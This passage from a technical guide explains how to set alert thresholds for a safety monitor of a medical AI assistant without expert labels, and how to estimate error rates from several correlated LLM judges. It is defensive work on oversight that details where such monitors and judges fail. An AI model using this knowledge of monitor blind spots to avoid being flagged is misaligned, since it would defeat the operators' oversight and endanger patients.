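The simplest method is to choose a share r of cases to flag, then set the threshold at the score that this share of recent cases reach or exceed (the 1 − r quantile). An operator with a fixed review budget can set r to the number of flags that reviewers can read, divided by the number of cases.

For the medical assistant, a 2% quota gives the loose threshold of 0.6, which flags the same 2,000 conversations in both worlds but is the better choice only in World B. A 0.5% quota gives the strict threshold, which is better only in World A.

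The operator also has to decide whether to keep the threshold at 0.6 or recalculate it every week. Suppose a faulty update turns 1,000 harmless conversations with low scores into violations that score above 0.9. With a fixed threshold, the number of flags jumps to 3,000, and somebody will probably ask why. If the threshold is instead recalculated each week to flag 2,000 conversations, the new violations push 1,000 conversations from the band out of the queue, about 200 of which are violations in World B. A fixed threshold is therefore safer, as long as reviewers can handle a sudden increase in flags.

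### A number of standard deviations above the mean

Another common rule sets the threshold at

mean + k × standard deviation,

often with k = 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 135 of 100,000 cases lie above this threshold. Monitor scores rarely follow one, because most cases score near zero and a few score high. For scores of any shape, the share at or above the threshold can be anything from zero to 1/(1 + k²), which is 10% for k = 3. The rule could therefore flag no conversations or 10,000. The operator can count how many it flags, but could have chosen that number directly with a quota.

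Violations also raise the threshold that is supposed to catch them. Suppose harmless conversations have a mean score of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With no violations, the threshold would be 0.4. If 5% of all conversations are violations that score 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.74. If 10% are, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the rule flags none of the violations.

*Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes a version that avoids this by taking the mean and standard deviation only from images labeled "normal", which requires labels. It also measures distance from the mean in both directions, so it flags unusually low scores, which would make no sense for the medical assistant.

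A more robust rule sets the threshold at the third quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the first and third quartiles). A few extreme scores hardly change the quartiles, but the number of flags still depends on the shape of the distribution. Out of 100,000 cases, the rule flags about 350 if the scores follow a bell curve and about 4,800 if they follow an exponential distribution.

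### An assumed or estimated share of violations

If the operator believes that a share γ of all cases are violations, an obvious approach is to flag the highest-scoring share γ of cases. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022) note in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that this gives a perfect result if γ is correct and every anomaly scores higher than every normal case.

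Real monitors don't rank cases perfectly, so flagging a share of conversations equal to the true share of violations can give a bad threshold. When the number of flags equals the number of violations, the number of false positives always equals the number of misses, regardless of what each error costs. In both worlds, this rule has a higher total cost than the better of the two candidate thresholds. In World A, the true share is 0.225%. If violations are spread evenly within each score range, flagging the top 225 conversations catches 90 violations, misses 135 and costs 2,835, compared with 800 for the strict threshold. In World B, the true share is 1%, and flagging the top 1,000 costs 14,700, compared with 11,500 for the loose threshold.

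Perini and colleagues estimate the share of anomalies from unlabelled data. They score each case with several anomaly detectors and group cases with similar sets of scores into clusters. Then they order the clusters from most to least anomalous and estimate the probability that the first cluster is anomalous, that the first two are, and so on. Adding up the sizes of the clusters, weighted by these probabilities, gives a range of plausible shares. The user has to guess how likely it is that the data contain no anomalies and how likely it is that more than 15% of the cases are anomalies. On 22 datasets with known anomalies, thresholds from this method led to better detection than those from several alternatives.

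The method assumes that each cluster contains only anomalies or only normal cases. This is reasonable for a broken sensor, whose readings are unlike any others, but doubtful for dosing advice, where a harmless reply and a dangerous one can differ by a single number. In the medical assistant's band, some conversations with the same scores are harmless and others are dangerous. If the other detectors' scores are also the same in both worlds, the method returns the same estimate in both, although the true shares differ by a factor of more than four.

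Later work has used simpler estimates. *Blind Localization and Clustering of Anomalies in Textures* (2024), on finding defects in images of materials, sorts the images into clusters and treats the one with the lowest average anomaly score as normal. The size of that cluster determines the quantile for the threshold. But a program that always forms several clusters will find false anomalies in a collection with no defects, whereas Perini and colleagues allow for the possibility that there are no anomalies.

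### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory is useful when the operator wants alarms so rare that the available data contain few or no examples of such high scores. The usual method is called peaks over threshold. The operator picks a fairly high starting score u and fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which scores exceed u. With n cases, of which N exceed u, and a target share q of cases to flag, the threshold is

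u + (σ / ξ) × ((q × n / N)^(−ξ) − 1),

where σ describes how widely the excesses spread and ξ how slowly they become rarer.

For the medical assistant, setting u = 0.6 leaves 2,000 scores above it. The 1,500 scores in the band and the 500 above the band fit an even spread from 0.6 to 1, for which σ = 0.4 and ξ = −1. Flagging 0.1% of conversations then requires a threshold of 0.98. Flagging one in a million requires 0.99998, which is too close to the top of the scale to be practical. Extrapolation makes more sense for scores without an upper limit, such as the error of a program that predicts sensor readings.

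The formula controls the share of cases above the threshold if the curve fits and future scores behave like past ones. It doesn't distinguish a high score caused by a fault from one caused by an ordinary change. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) reports this problem in data on water quality and online payments, where long-term trends shifted. Two of the models tested could not reproduce the new trends, so their errors grew and peaks over threshold produced false positives. The flags from these two models had almost no correlation with the real anomalies.

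### Calibration on cases presumed clean

Conformal calibration makes no assumption about the shape of the scores, but it requires n cases that are harmless and come from the same source as the harmless cases the monitor will see. For each new case, the operator counts how many of these calibration cases score at least as high. If that number is c, the operator calculates

p = (1 + c) / (n + 1)

and flags the case if p is no higher than a chosen limit α. A new harmless case is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability of flagging it is at most α.

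With 999 harmless conversations and α = 1%, for example, the monitor flags a conversation if it scores above the tenth-highest of the 999. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so α = 1% requires at least 99 harmless conversations and α = 0.1% requires at least 999.

This directly controls the false-positive rate, unlike the methods above. But it caps that rate in the same way as the Neyman–Pearson rule, and caps of 1% and 2% each led to the wrong threshold in one of the two worlds.

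The calibration cases are also rarely as clean as the operator hopes. Suppose the operator presumes that last week's conversations are all harmless and sets α to 2%. This is the 2% quota again, and some of the 2,000 highest-scoring conversations are violations. Only 1.8% of harmless conversations score that high in World A and 1.5% in World B. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that with n₀ harmless cases and n₁ violations in the calibration data, the false-positive rate is at most

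α − n₁ / (n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of those violations that score no higher than the threshold. In World B, F is 0.5 and the formula gives 1.5%.

With contaminated data, the monitor therefore usually flags too few cases, raising fewer false alarms than planned but missing more violations. Bashari and colleagues found this on nine datasets. The loss of detections is greatest when α is low, because a few violations can then account for most of the top scores. Setting the threshold at the highest score in supposedly normal data is the most fragile rule, because a single unnoticed anomaly can determine the threshold. Correia and colleagues note that such anomalies push it too high. If violations tend to score lower than harmless cases, contamination instead raises false alarms above the planned rate.

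Deleting the most suspicious calibration cases without reviewing them makes the threshold too low. Suppose the operator removes the 500 conversations that score at least 0.9, then sets the threshold to flag 1% of the rest. At least 300 of the 500 were harmless, and the monitor will flag harmless conversations like them. The actual false-positive rate is then about 1.3% in World A and 1.1% in World B. Bashari and colleagues instead label the highest-scoring calibration cases, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only the confirmed violations.

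Contamination can also damage the scores themselves if developers train the monitor on data they presume is clean. On the water-quality data, Boggia and colleagues found that the correlation between flags and true anomalies fell from 0.76 when the training data had no anomalies to 0.63 when it had 1.4%. On credit card data with 0.2% anomalies, the difference was within the noise.

### Nominal and realised false-alarm rates

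Even clean calibration data can give a false-alarm rate far from the nominal one, because cases are often not independent. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, tested a monitor for AI agents that plan the maintenance of machines. It compares each new prediction of an engine's remaining life with the predictions it recently accepted for that engine, and sends implausible ones to a human. The target was to send on at most 5% of predictions when nobody was tampering with the data. On 100 simulated jet engines, the realised rates were:

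| What the monitor compares a prediction with | Calibrated on single predictions | Calibrated on whole engine histories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last 5 accepted predictions | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| Last 10 accepted predictions | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Last 30 accepted predictions | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| A fixed physical range | 5.8% | 0.4% |

When the monitor rejects a prediction, that prediction isn't added to the engine's history. The monitor then checks the next prediction against an outdated history and may reject it too, so one false alarm can start a run of them. Successive predictions also share 29 of their 30 cycles of sensor data, so thousands of them provide much less evidence than thousands of independent cases.

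Arunkumar and colleagues solved this by treating each engine's whole history as one case and measuring the share of it that the running monitor rejected. But a false-alarm target of 5% requires at least 19 engines, and a target of 1% requires at least 99. With 50 engines and a target of 1%, the procedure sets the threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm, so it meets the target but misses every violation. The guarantee also holds only on average across engines, so the false-alarm rate for an unusual engine can exceed the target.

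In simulations where engines ran until they failed, calibrating on whole histories reduced the false-alarm rate from 9.8% to 3.3%, but the share of healthy moments at which a hidden attacker could trigger needless maintenance rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

The operator of the medical assistant has a similar problem if a few patients account for many conversations, and should then count patients instead. The operator also needs to decide whether the limit applies to messages or conversations, because a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of messages could flag up to 20% of harmless 20-message conversations. Calibrating on the highest score in each conversation avoids this.

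In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) calibrated thresholds on the highest score in each transcript of an AI agent's work. They set each threshold so that about 10% of 58 harmless transcripts would exceed it, then kept it fixed. On 525 other harmless transcripts, the false warning rate ranged from 1.3% to 13.0% across 12 combinations of language model and monitoring method.

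Part of this is chance. With 58 calibration cases and a nominal rate of 10%, the realised rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With 999 cases it would be about 1 point. Tied scores also contribute, because language models often score in whole numbers from 1 to 10. For one monitor that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of harmless transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none, so no threshold gave a rate of 10%. Averaging several scores for the same transcript gives a finer scale.

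These differences also affect misses. The monitor with the realised rate of 1.3% caught 54% of the harmful transcripts. The same method with a different language model had a realised rate of 8.0% and caught 92%. Both had a nominal rate of 10%.

Conditions can also change after calibration. Suppose the medical assistant's monitor flags 10% of harmless conversations about doses and no other harmless ones. If 10% of the calibration conversations are about doses, the false-positive rate is 1%. If that share rises to 30% in live conversations, the rate rises to 3%, even though the assistant and the monitor work as before. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this kind of change by calibrating on engines with steady behaviour and then monitoring engines that switched between operating conditions. The average rate stayed below the target, at 4.0%, but one of the ten repetitions reached 6.1%. The guarantee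 no longer applies after such a change, so an operator could not have relied on the average staying below the target.

### Abstaining between two thresholds

Google DeepMind's probes send a case to a larger model when its score falls between two thresholds. A monitor can also abstain on such cases and leave them to an expert. Estievenart and colleagues used this approach to find faults in infrared images of the receivers in two solar power plants. They tried many pairs of thresholds on labelled images and kept only those for which a statistical test supported a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The test allows for the number of pairs tried, so the chance of keeping any pair whose true rate exceeds 10% is also at most 10%. From these, they chose the pair with the lowest sum of false-positive rate, miss rate and abstention rate.

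They then ran the system on five months of data from one plant and six from the other. The false-positive rate stayed under control and the system rarely abstained. This is better evidence than most studies provide, because the test lasted for months after calibration. However, the method needs a small set of labels, so an operator who has none can't use it. Adding the three rates also gives them equal weight, which is as arbitrary here as in Youden's J. A system that abstains on every image has no false positives, so a low error rate means little unless the abstention rate is low too.

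For the medical assistant, abstaining between 0.6 and 0.9 would mean sending replies with those scores to a pharmacist. If every flag already goes to a pharmacist, this is the same as using the loose threshold of 0.6 alone. Two thresholds make a difference when a flag triggers an automatic action. The assistant could then block replies that score at least 0.9 and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 for review. It would still miss every violation that scores below 0.6.

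### What labels revealed afterwards

Some researchers set thresholds without certain labels and then used those labels to check the result. In an early example, Dang and colleagues (2024) tested 24 image monitors against nine threats, such as unfamiliar objects, blurred images and deliberate attacks. Thresholds tuned with examples of the threat being tested did better than thresholds tuned without them. When those examples were missing, tuning on ordinary data alone worked at least as well as adding a mixture of other threats. An operator who invents a few violations to tune a monitor should therefore not expect the threshold to suit real ones.

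Dang and colleagues also tested their field's customary rule of accepting 95% of the classifier's correct answers, which resembles conformal calibration with α = 5%. Compared with thresholds tuned on labels, the rule produced fewer false positives but more misses, and it scored worse on F1 and on another measure that balances the two errors. Each measure has a built-in weighting of the two errors, so the result doesn't prove that the rule is wrong for an operator who strongly prefers to avoid false positives.

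A threshold set without labels can even be the better one. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) compares thresholds set with and without labelled defects for two inspection methods. For the first method, accuracy was 93.1% with labels and 90.3% without, which looks like a small loss. But the published precision and sensitivity imply the following numbers for every 1,000 defects:

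| | Defects missed | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First method, with labels | 78 | 61 |
| First method, without labels | 17 | 178 |
| Second method, with labels | 0 | 555 |
| Second method, without labels | 0 | 684 |

For the first method, the threshold set without labels is better if a missed defect is more than about twice as bad as a false positive, which seems likely for medical products. For the second method, the threshold set with labels is better however the two errors are weighted. Nobody could have known either result before seeing the labels. About half of the test items were defective, but on a real production line with few defects, false positives would matter much more.

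Many benchmark results are a poor guide to how a provisional threshold will perform, because researchers use labels to choose the threshold. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), on anomalies in time series, tries every possible threshold on the test data and reports the highest F1, which it describes as standard practice. Nyyssölä and colleagues also used labels to find the best threshold in their study of software logs, and they state that their F1 scores show only what could be possible. Choosing thresholds this way is fair for comparing scores, but an operator without labels shouldn't expect to match the published figures.

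### Choosing a method and stating its limits

The choice should depend on what the operator most needs to control:

| Situation | Method |
| --- | --- |
| Review time is the main limit | A quota, used to set a threshold that then stays fixed |
| False positives do serious harm, and someone has checked enough independent harmless cases from the live system | Conformal calibration |
| Scores have no upper limit, and alarms must be rarer than the data can show directly | Peaks over threshold |
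| A flag triggers an automatic action | An upper threshold for the action and a lower one for review |

An operator who is unsure should use the quota, because it requires the fewest assumptions and the workload is easy to check. A threshold set as a number of standard deviations is a quota of unknown size, so there is little reason to choose it. An assumed share of violations can help with planning, but it shouldn't determine the threshold by itself.

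Whichever method the operator uses, a written statement should accompany the threshold so that nobody later mistakes it for a tested one. It should give the method and the data behind it, what the threshold controls, what remains unknown, and when the operator will reconsider it. For the medical assistant's loose threshold, it could read:

> The monitor flags every conversation that scores 0.6 or more. The operator chose this threshold using one week of scores and no expert labels, to produce about 2,000 flags a week, which pharmacists need 333 hours to review. Nobody yet knows what share of violations the monitor catches or what share of its flags are correct. If at most 1% of conversations are violations, the false-positive rate is no higher than about 2%, as long as conversations remain similar to those of that week. Within two months, experts will label conversations from both sides of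 the threshold, and the operator will then keep or change it. The operator will reconsider it sooner if weekly flags fall below 1,600 or rise above 2,400, or if anyone changes the assistant or the monitor.

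## Estimating error rates from several imperfect judges

While experts are unavailable, the operator could have several models judge the 1,500 conversations whose scores fall between the medical assistant's two thresholds. Treating one model's judgments as the truth gives misleading error rates, as the earlier example of a second model showed. Latent class analysis treats the truth as unknown and estimates all the judges' error rates together from how often they agree. Medical researchers use it when no available test detects a disease perfectly.

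### How agreement can reveal accuracy

Suppose three judges read the same 1,500 conversations, each judge flags 330 of them (22%), and any two judges both flag 246. If their decisions were independent, any two judges would both flag only about 73 (22% of 22% of the conversations). Latent class analysis assumes that this excess arises only because some conversations are violations and every judge is more likely to flag those.

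This assumption is called conditional independence. Among violations, a miss by one judge must not make a miss by another more likely, and the same must hold for false positives among harmless conversations. Let b be the share of violations and J a judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). The excess for judges 1 and 2, as a share of all conversations, is then

b × (1 − b) × J₁ × J₂.

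Three pairs of judges give three such equations. Each judge's flag rate gives one more, and so does the number of conversations that all three flag. Suppose the full results are:

| Judges that flag | Conversations |
| --- | --- |
| all three | 219 |
| exactly two | 81 |
| exactly one | 171 |
| none | 1,029 |

Apart from rounding, there is only one solution in which the judges do better than chance. It has 300 violations, and each judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. World B also has 300 violations, and the loose threshold is better there.

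### Counting unknowns

With R judges there are 2^R possible patterns of flags. Their shares add up to one, so 2^R − 1 of them are free to vary. The 2R + 1 unknowns are the base rate and each judge's two error rates.

| | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

With two tests in one population, infinitely many combinations of error rates fit the data. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by adding a second population with a different base rate. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, the second one adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its base rate. Swapping the sick and the healthy still gives another solution that fits equally well, so the researcher also has to assume that the tests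 are better than chance.

Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% and 3.1%, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found among 362 patients from the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. However, Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, and both of their tests measured a skin reaction on the arm. The method may have worked here mainly because the tests made so few errors.

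Even with enough frequencies, an estimate can be too imprecise to be useful. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an analysis of 411 burglary and car theft trials that used the judge and the jury as the two tests and the two crimes as the two populations. The estimated rate at which judges convict innocent defendants was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

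Two suitable populations would be hard to find for the medical assistant. Conversations that mention a medicine contain more violations than others, but language models probably also raise more false alarms on them. If the error rates differ between the populations, the second adds five unknowns but only three frequencies.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

Suppose World A is the true one, so only 15 of the 1,500 conversations are violations. In another 285, the assistant quotes the maximum dose from a leaflet without advising the patient to change anything. If the judges flag these harmless conversations as often as real violations, and otherwise err independently, they produce the same table as before. Latent class analysis again estimates 300 violations and a false-positive rate of 5%, but that rate is actually 21%. The operator would choose the loose threshold, whose weekly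 loss is 1,185 units higher than that of the strict one.

The analysis has found a real group of conversations that look to a language model like dosing advice, but the judges' answers don't show that most of them are harmless. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derived explicit formulas for three tests and concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

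Spencer explains why the model usually underestimates error rates. The latent class is the group of cases that the model finds. If each judge flags this class at least as often as the rest, and if a case's true status doesn't affect the judges' flags once its latent class is known, then the true error rates are at least as high as the model's. In World A, for example, the judges flag 5% of the 1,200 ordinary harmless conversations and 90% of the 285 harmless ones that quote a leaflet. The true false-positive rate is the weighted average of these two rates, so it must be at least 5%.

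He gives two examples in which researchers knew the truth and could check:

| | Error | Latent class estimate | True rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three hearing tests, 666 people | false positives | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |
| | misses | 16%, 24%, 10% | 34%, 38%, 25% |
| Three survey questions about bad grades, 954 graduates | false positives | 3%, 1%, 3% | 3%, 2%, 3% |
| | misses | 2%, 45%, 1% | 26%, 59%, 25% |

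In the survey, a miss is a graduate who got a bad grade but did not report it. Someone who wants to hide a bad grade, or has forgotten it, will probably leave it out however the question is phrased, so the three questions tend to miss the same people.

Spencer points out that an operator who uses the estimates as lower limits on the true error rates still doesn't know the balance between misses and false alarms, because the estimated base rate is wrong too. The choice between thresholds depends on this balance. In World A, the model implies that each judge missed 30 violations and raised 60 false alarms, but the true numbers are one or two misses and about 317 false alarms.

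### Models that allow for correlated errors

The model can include correlations between the judges' errors, but this takes more judges. With three judges, adding a correlation for each pair, separately for violations and harmless cases, raises the number of unknowns from 7 to 13, but there are still only 7 frequencies. At least five judges are needed to have as many frequencies as unknowns, with 31 of each.

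*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares such models using simulations of five tests. The simple model did well when errors were independent. In one scenario, the tests had sensitivities of 55 to 70%, and some pairs shared more errors than others. With 3,000 simulated people in that scenario, the simple model's 95% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value only 29% of the time.

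A popular alternative, the latent trait model, describes the ten correlations within each class with only five numbers. In the same scenario, its combined error for sensitivity and specificity was 11 to 12 percentage points with 300 people and more than 13 with 3,000. With more data, its estimates became more precise but still relied on a wrong correlation structure. The most flexible model had a combined error of 4 to 6 points with 3,000 people, depending on the assumptions made in advance about the correlations, which an operator without labels has little basis for choosing.

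### Why two thresholds on one monitor are not two tests

It is tempting to use the strict and the loose threshold as the two tests in Hui and Walter's method. But every conversation that the strict threshold flags is also flagged by the loose one, so one of the four patterns, flagged by the strict threshold only, never occurs. If errors were independent, its share would be

b × s_strict × (1 − s_loose) + (1 − b) × f_strict × (1 − f_loose),

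where s is sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. This sum can be zero only if both terms are zero. Since the strict threshold flags something and the loose one passes something, the only solution in which both do better than chance has s_loose = 1 and f_strict = 0.

The method would therefore estimate a miss rate of zero for the loose threshold and a false-alarm rate of zero for the strict one. Both estimates are wrong in World A and in World B. The method would give the same two estimates for any monitor and any two thresholds, whatever the data, and adding a second population doesn't change them.

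### How independent language models are

Asking the same model several times is almost as bad. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under three different prompts. A standard way to express shared errors is the effective number of independent judgements,

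n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judgements and ρ the average correlation between them. However large n becomes, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers, ten judgements by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

A latent class model that assumed independent errors underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the true value. Adding one parameter for the correlation between errors raised the intervals' coverage to 90% on the balanced set, but estimating that parameter takes at least five judgements per case.

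Using different models as judges helps, but less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

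The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models were only weakly correlated (about 0.07). Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models were much less accurate, and a majority vote of the three frontier models was still slightly better than a majority vote of all eleven models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All of them were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Dawid–Skene, a latent class method for combining raters, and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.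 These figures may overstate the problem, because the answer counted as correct was the majority vote of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most.

Kim and colleagues found an extreme case in which a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. They also found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

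### What disagreement can rule out

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes a method that needs neither labels nor independent judges. The operator sets a minimum standard for each judge. A program then searches for a possible set of correct answers under which every judge would meet its standard. If no such set exists, at least one judge must fall short.

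Suppose the operator requires each of two judges to be right on at least 90% of the violations and 90% of the harmless conversations in the band. If there are V violations, an acceptable judge flags between 0.9V and 0.9V + 150 conversations, so two acceptable judges can differ by at most 150 flags. If one flags 300 and the other 700, at least one of them fails the requirement, and this triggers the alarm.

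Comparing the judges' decisions on each conversation reveals more than comparing how many conversations they flag. An acceptable judge makes at most 150 errors, so two acceptable judges can disagree on at most 300 conversations. If two judges each flag 300 conversations with no overlap, they disagree on 600, which sets off the alarm even though their counts are equal.

Shared errors cannot cause a false alarm, as long as every conversation has a correct answer. But an alarm doesn't identify the bad judge, and the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the judges are accurate enough. The three judges in World A have a specificity of only 79%, well below the required 90%, yet no alarm goes off because any two of them disagree on just 168 conversations. The strict and loose thresholds disagree on 1,500 conversations, so they make at least 1,500 errors between them, but this doesn't show which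 is better.

### Correcting a judge with known error rates

If experts have labelled some conversations, the operator can measure a judge's error rates and correct its counts. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, c its specificity and b the true share of violations. The share p that the judge flags consists of the violations it catches and its false positives:

p = s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b) = (s + c − 1) × b + (1 − c).

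Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

b = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting for the judge's error rates when the judge is a language model, because the uncorrected share is too high when the true share is low and too low when it is high. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 5.85% of the band in World A and 22% in World B. Both exceed the break-even share of 4.8%, so an operator who used them would choose the loose threshold in both worlds. The corrected shares are 1% and 20%, which lead to the right choice in each world.

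The correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1, the judge's J, is close to zero, because any error in p or c is divided by J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a J of 0.09 for one judge grading one model's answers to biology questions. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies such errors by about eleven. The 95% interval for that J included zero, so the judge may have been no better than chance.

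Even a good judge can produce a misleading estimate if its measured specificity is slightly wrong, because when violations are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can exceed the violation rate. If the true specificity is 90%, not the measured 95%, the judge flags 10.8% of the band in World A. The corrected estimate of the violation rate is then 6.8%, and the operator chooses the wrong threshold even though J is at least 0.80.

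The operator should therefore measure the judge's errors on conversations from the band. Testing a judge on harmless conversations that score near zero will probably overstate its specificity in the band, where harmless conversations look more like violations. Fiedler shows the danger with the biology questions, where using one set of measured error rates for two models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The labels also have to be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that comparing a judge with imperfect human labels measures its agreement with the labeller rather than with the truth.

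### A judge that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic verdicts of a deployed ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore with human review of test conversations. In one batch, the system caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that reviewers found (22%, 95% confidence interval 6 to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations it flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

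They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to a system that flags 10% of conversations. With a sensitivity of 18 to 22% and a specificity of 95 to 100%, the true share of defective conversations would be between 29% and 56%. They warn that this is only a rough illustration, because they did not measure specificity and their sensitivity figure is for recurring problems rather than conversations. The unmeasured specificity matters a lot, since at 90% the same formula gives a share of zero.

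The results of a judge that never flags anything can't be corrected. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula becomes 0 / 0 and any share of defects fits. If labels had shown that a judge's sensitivity was 20%, zero flags in 100 conversations would suggest that no more than about 15% were defective, because a higher share would probably have produced at least one flag. But in this batch the system caught none of the 23 confirmed defects, so there was no evidence that its sensitivity was above zero.

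The language model inside the system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. None of these notes led to a failed verdict, because the developers had based the verdict only on missing replies and fixed rules. An operator whose judge flags nothing should check for such a fault before concluding that the model cannot recognise violations.

### Prediction-powered estimates

Another way to combine a judge with a few labels is prediction-powered inference. Experts label a random sample, and the operator measures how much the judge overestimates the violation rate in that sample. The operator then subtracts this error from the violation rate the judge reports for the remaining cases. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its answers predict the labels poorly.

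*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen estimates in large samples. Its formulas give the approximate standard errors below for the share of violations in the medical assistant's band. Experts label 100 random conversations, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads the other 1,400.

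| Method | World A (true share 1%) | World B (true share 20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert labels alone | 1.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered | 2.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

In World B, all three corrections are more precise than the labels alone. In World A, two of them are much less precise, because the judge's false positives add more noise than its few correct flags remove. The tuned version is the safest choice, but when violations are rare, it is barely more precise than the labels alone.

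Prediction-powered estimates remain valid however the judge makes its errors, because the labelled sample shows their average effect. That sample must come from the same conversations as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that these estimates can become biased if the share of violations changes after labelling, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

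### Checking the judges before ranking the thresholds

Latent class analysis can help rank the two thresholds when its estimate is far from the break-even number of 72 violations in the band. If the estimate is 300, chance error is unlikely to change the ranking, so the main danger is a mistake that the judges share. Shared mistakes are less likely if the judges use different evidence, for example if one is a language model that reads the reply and another is a program that compares any dose in it with the patient's prescription.

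Experts can test for shared false positives by labelling a few of the conversations that all three judges flagged. Practically all 219 of these are violations in World B, but only about 11 (5%) are in World A. Labelling ten randomly chosen conversations from this group would nearly always distinguish the two worlds.

Violations that every judge misses are harder to find. Suppose the judges' answers imply only 15 violations in the band, which makes the strict threshold look better. Another 57 among the roughly 1,270 conversations that no judge flagged would reverse the ranking, but experts who labelled ten random conversations from that group would find none of them 63% of the time. Checking a low estimate therefore takes more expert labels than checking a high one. If the estimate is close to 72, or the experts find a mistake that the judges share, the operator needs expert labels for a random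 sample of the whole band.

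## Choosing which cases experts should label

The medical assistant's two thresholds differ only on the 1,500 conversations a week that score between 0.6 and 0.9, so choosing between them requires expert labels only from that band. Experts need to label just enough of these conversations to tell whether the share of violations is above or below the 4.8% cut-off.

### Sampling the band

Suppose experts label 200 conversations drawn at random from the band, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each. The typical results are:

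| | Violations among the 200 | 95% confidence interval for the band | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World A | 2 | 0.1% to 3.6% | strict |
| World B | 40 | 15% to 26% | loose |

Neither interval contains 4.8%, so either result settles the choice.

An unlucky sample may not show which threshold is better. The whole interval lies below 4.8% if the experts find at most three violations in the 200 conversations, and above it if they find at least 17. A count from four to 16 is inconclusive, which happens in about 13% of samples in World A and almost never in World B. The operator can then label more conversations, or go by the best estimate and use the loose threshold if at least ten of the 200 are violations. A wrong choice does little damage when the true rate is near 4.8%. If the band holds 60 violations, the loss from using the loose threshold by mistake is 240 units a week, compared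 with 4,800 from using the strict one in World B.

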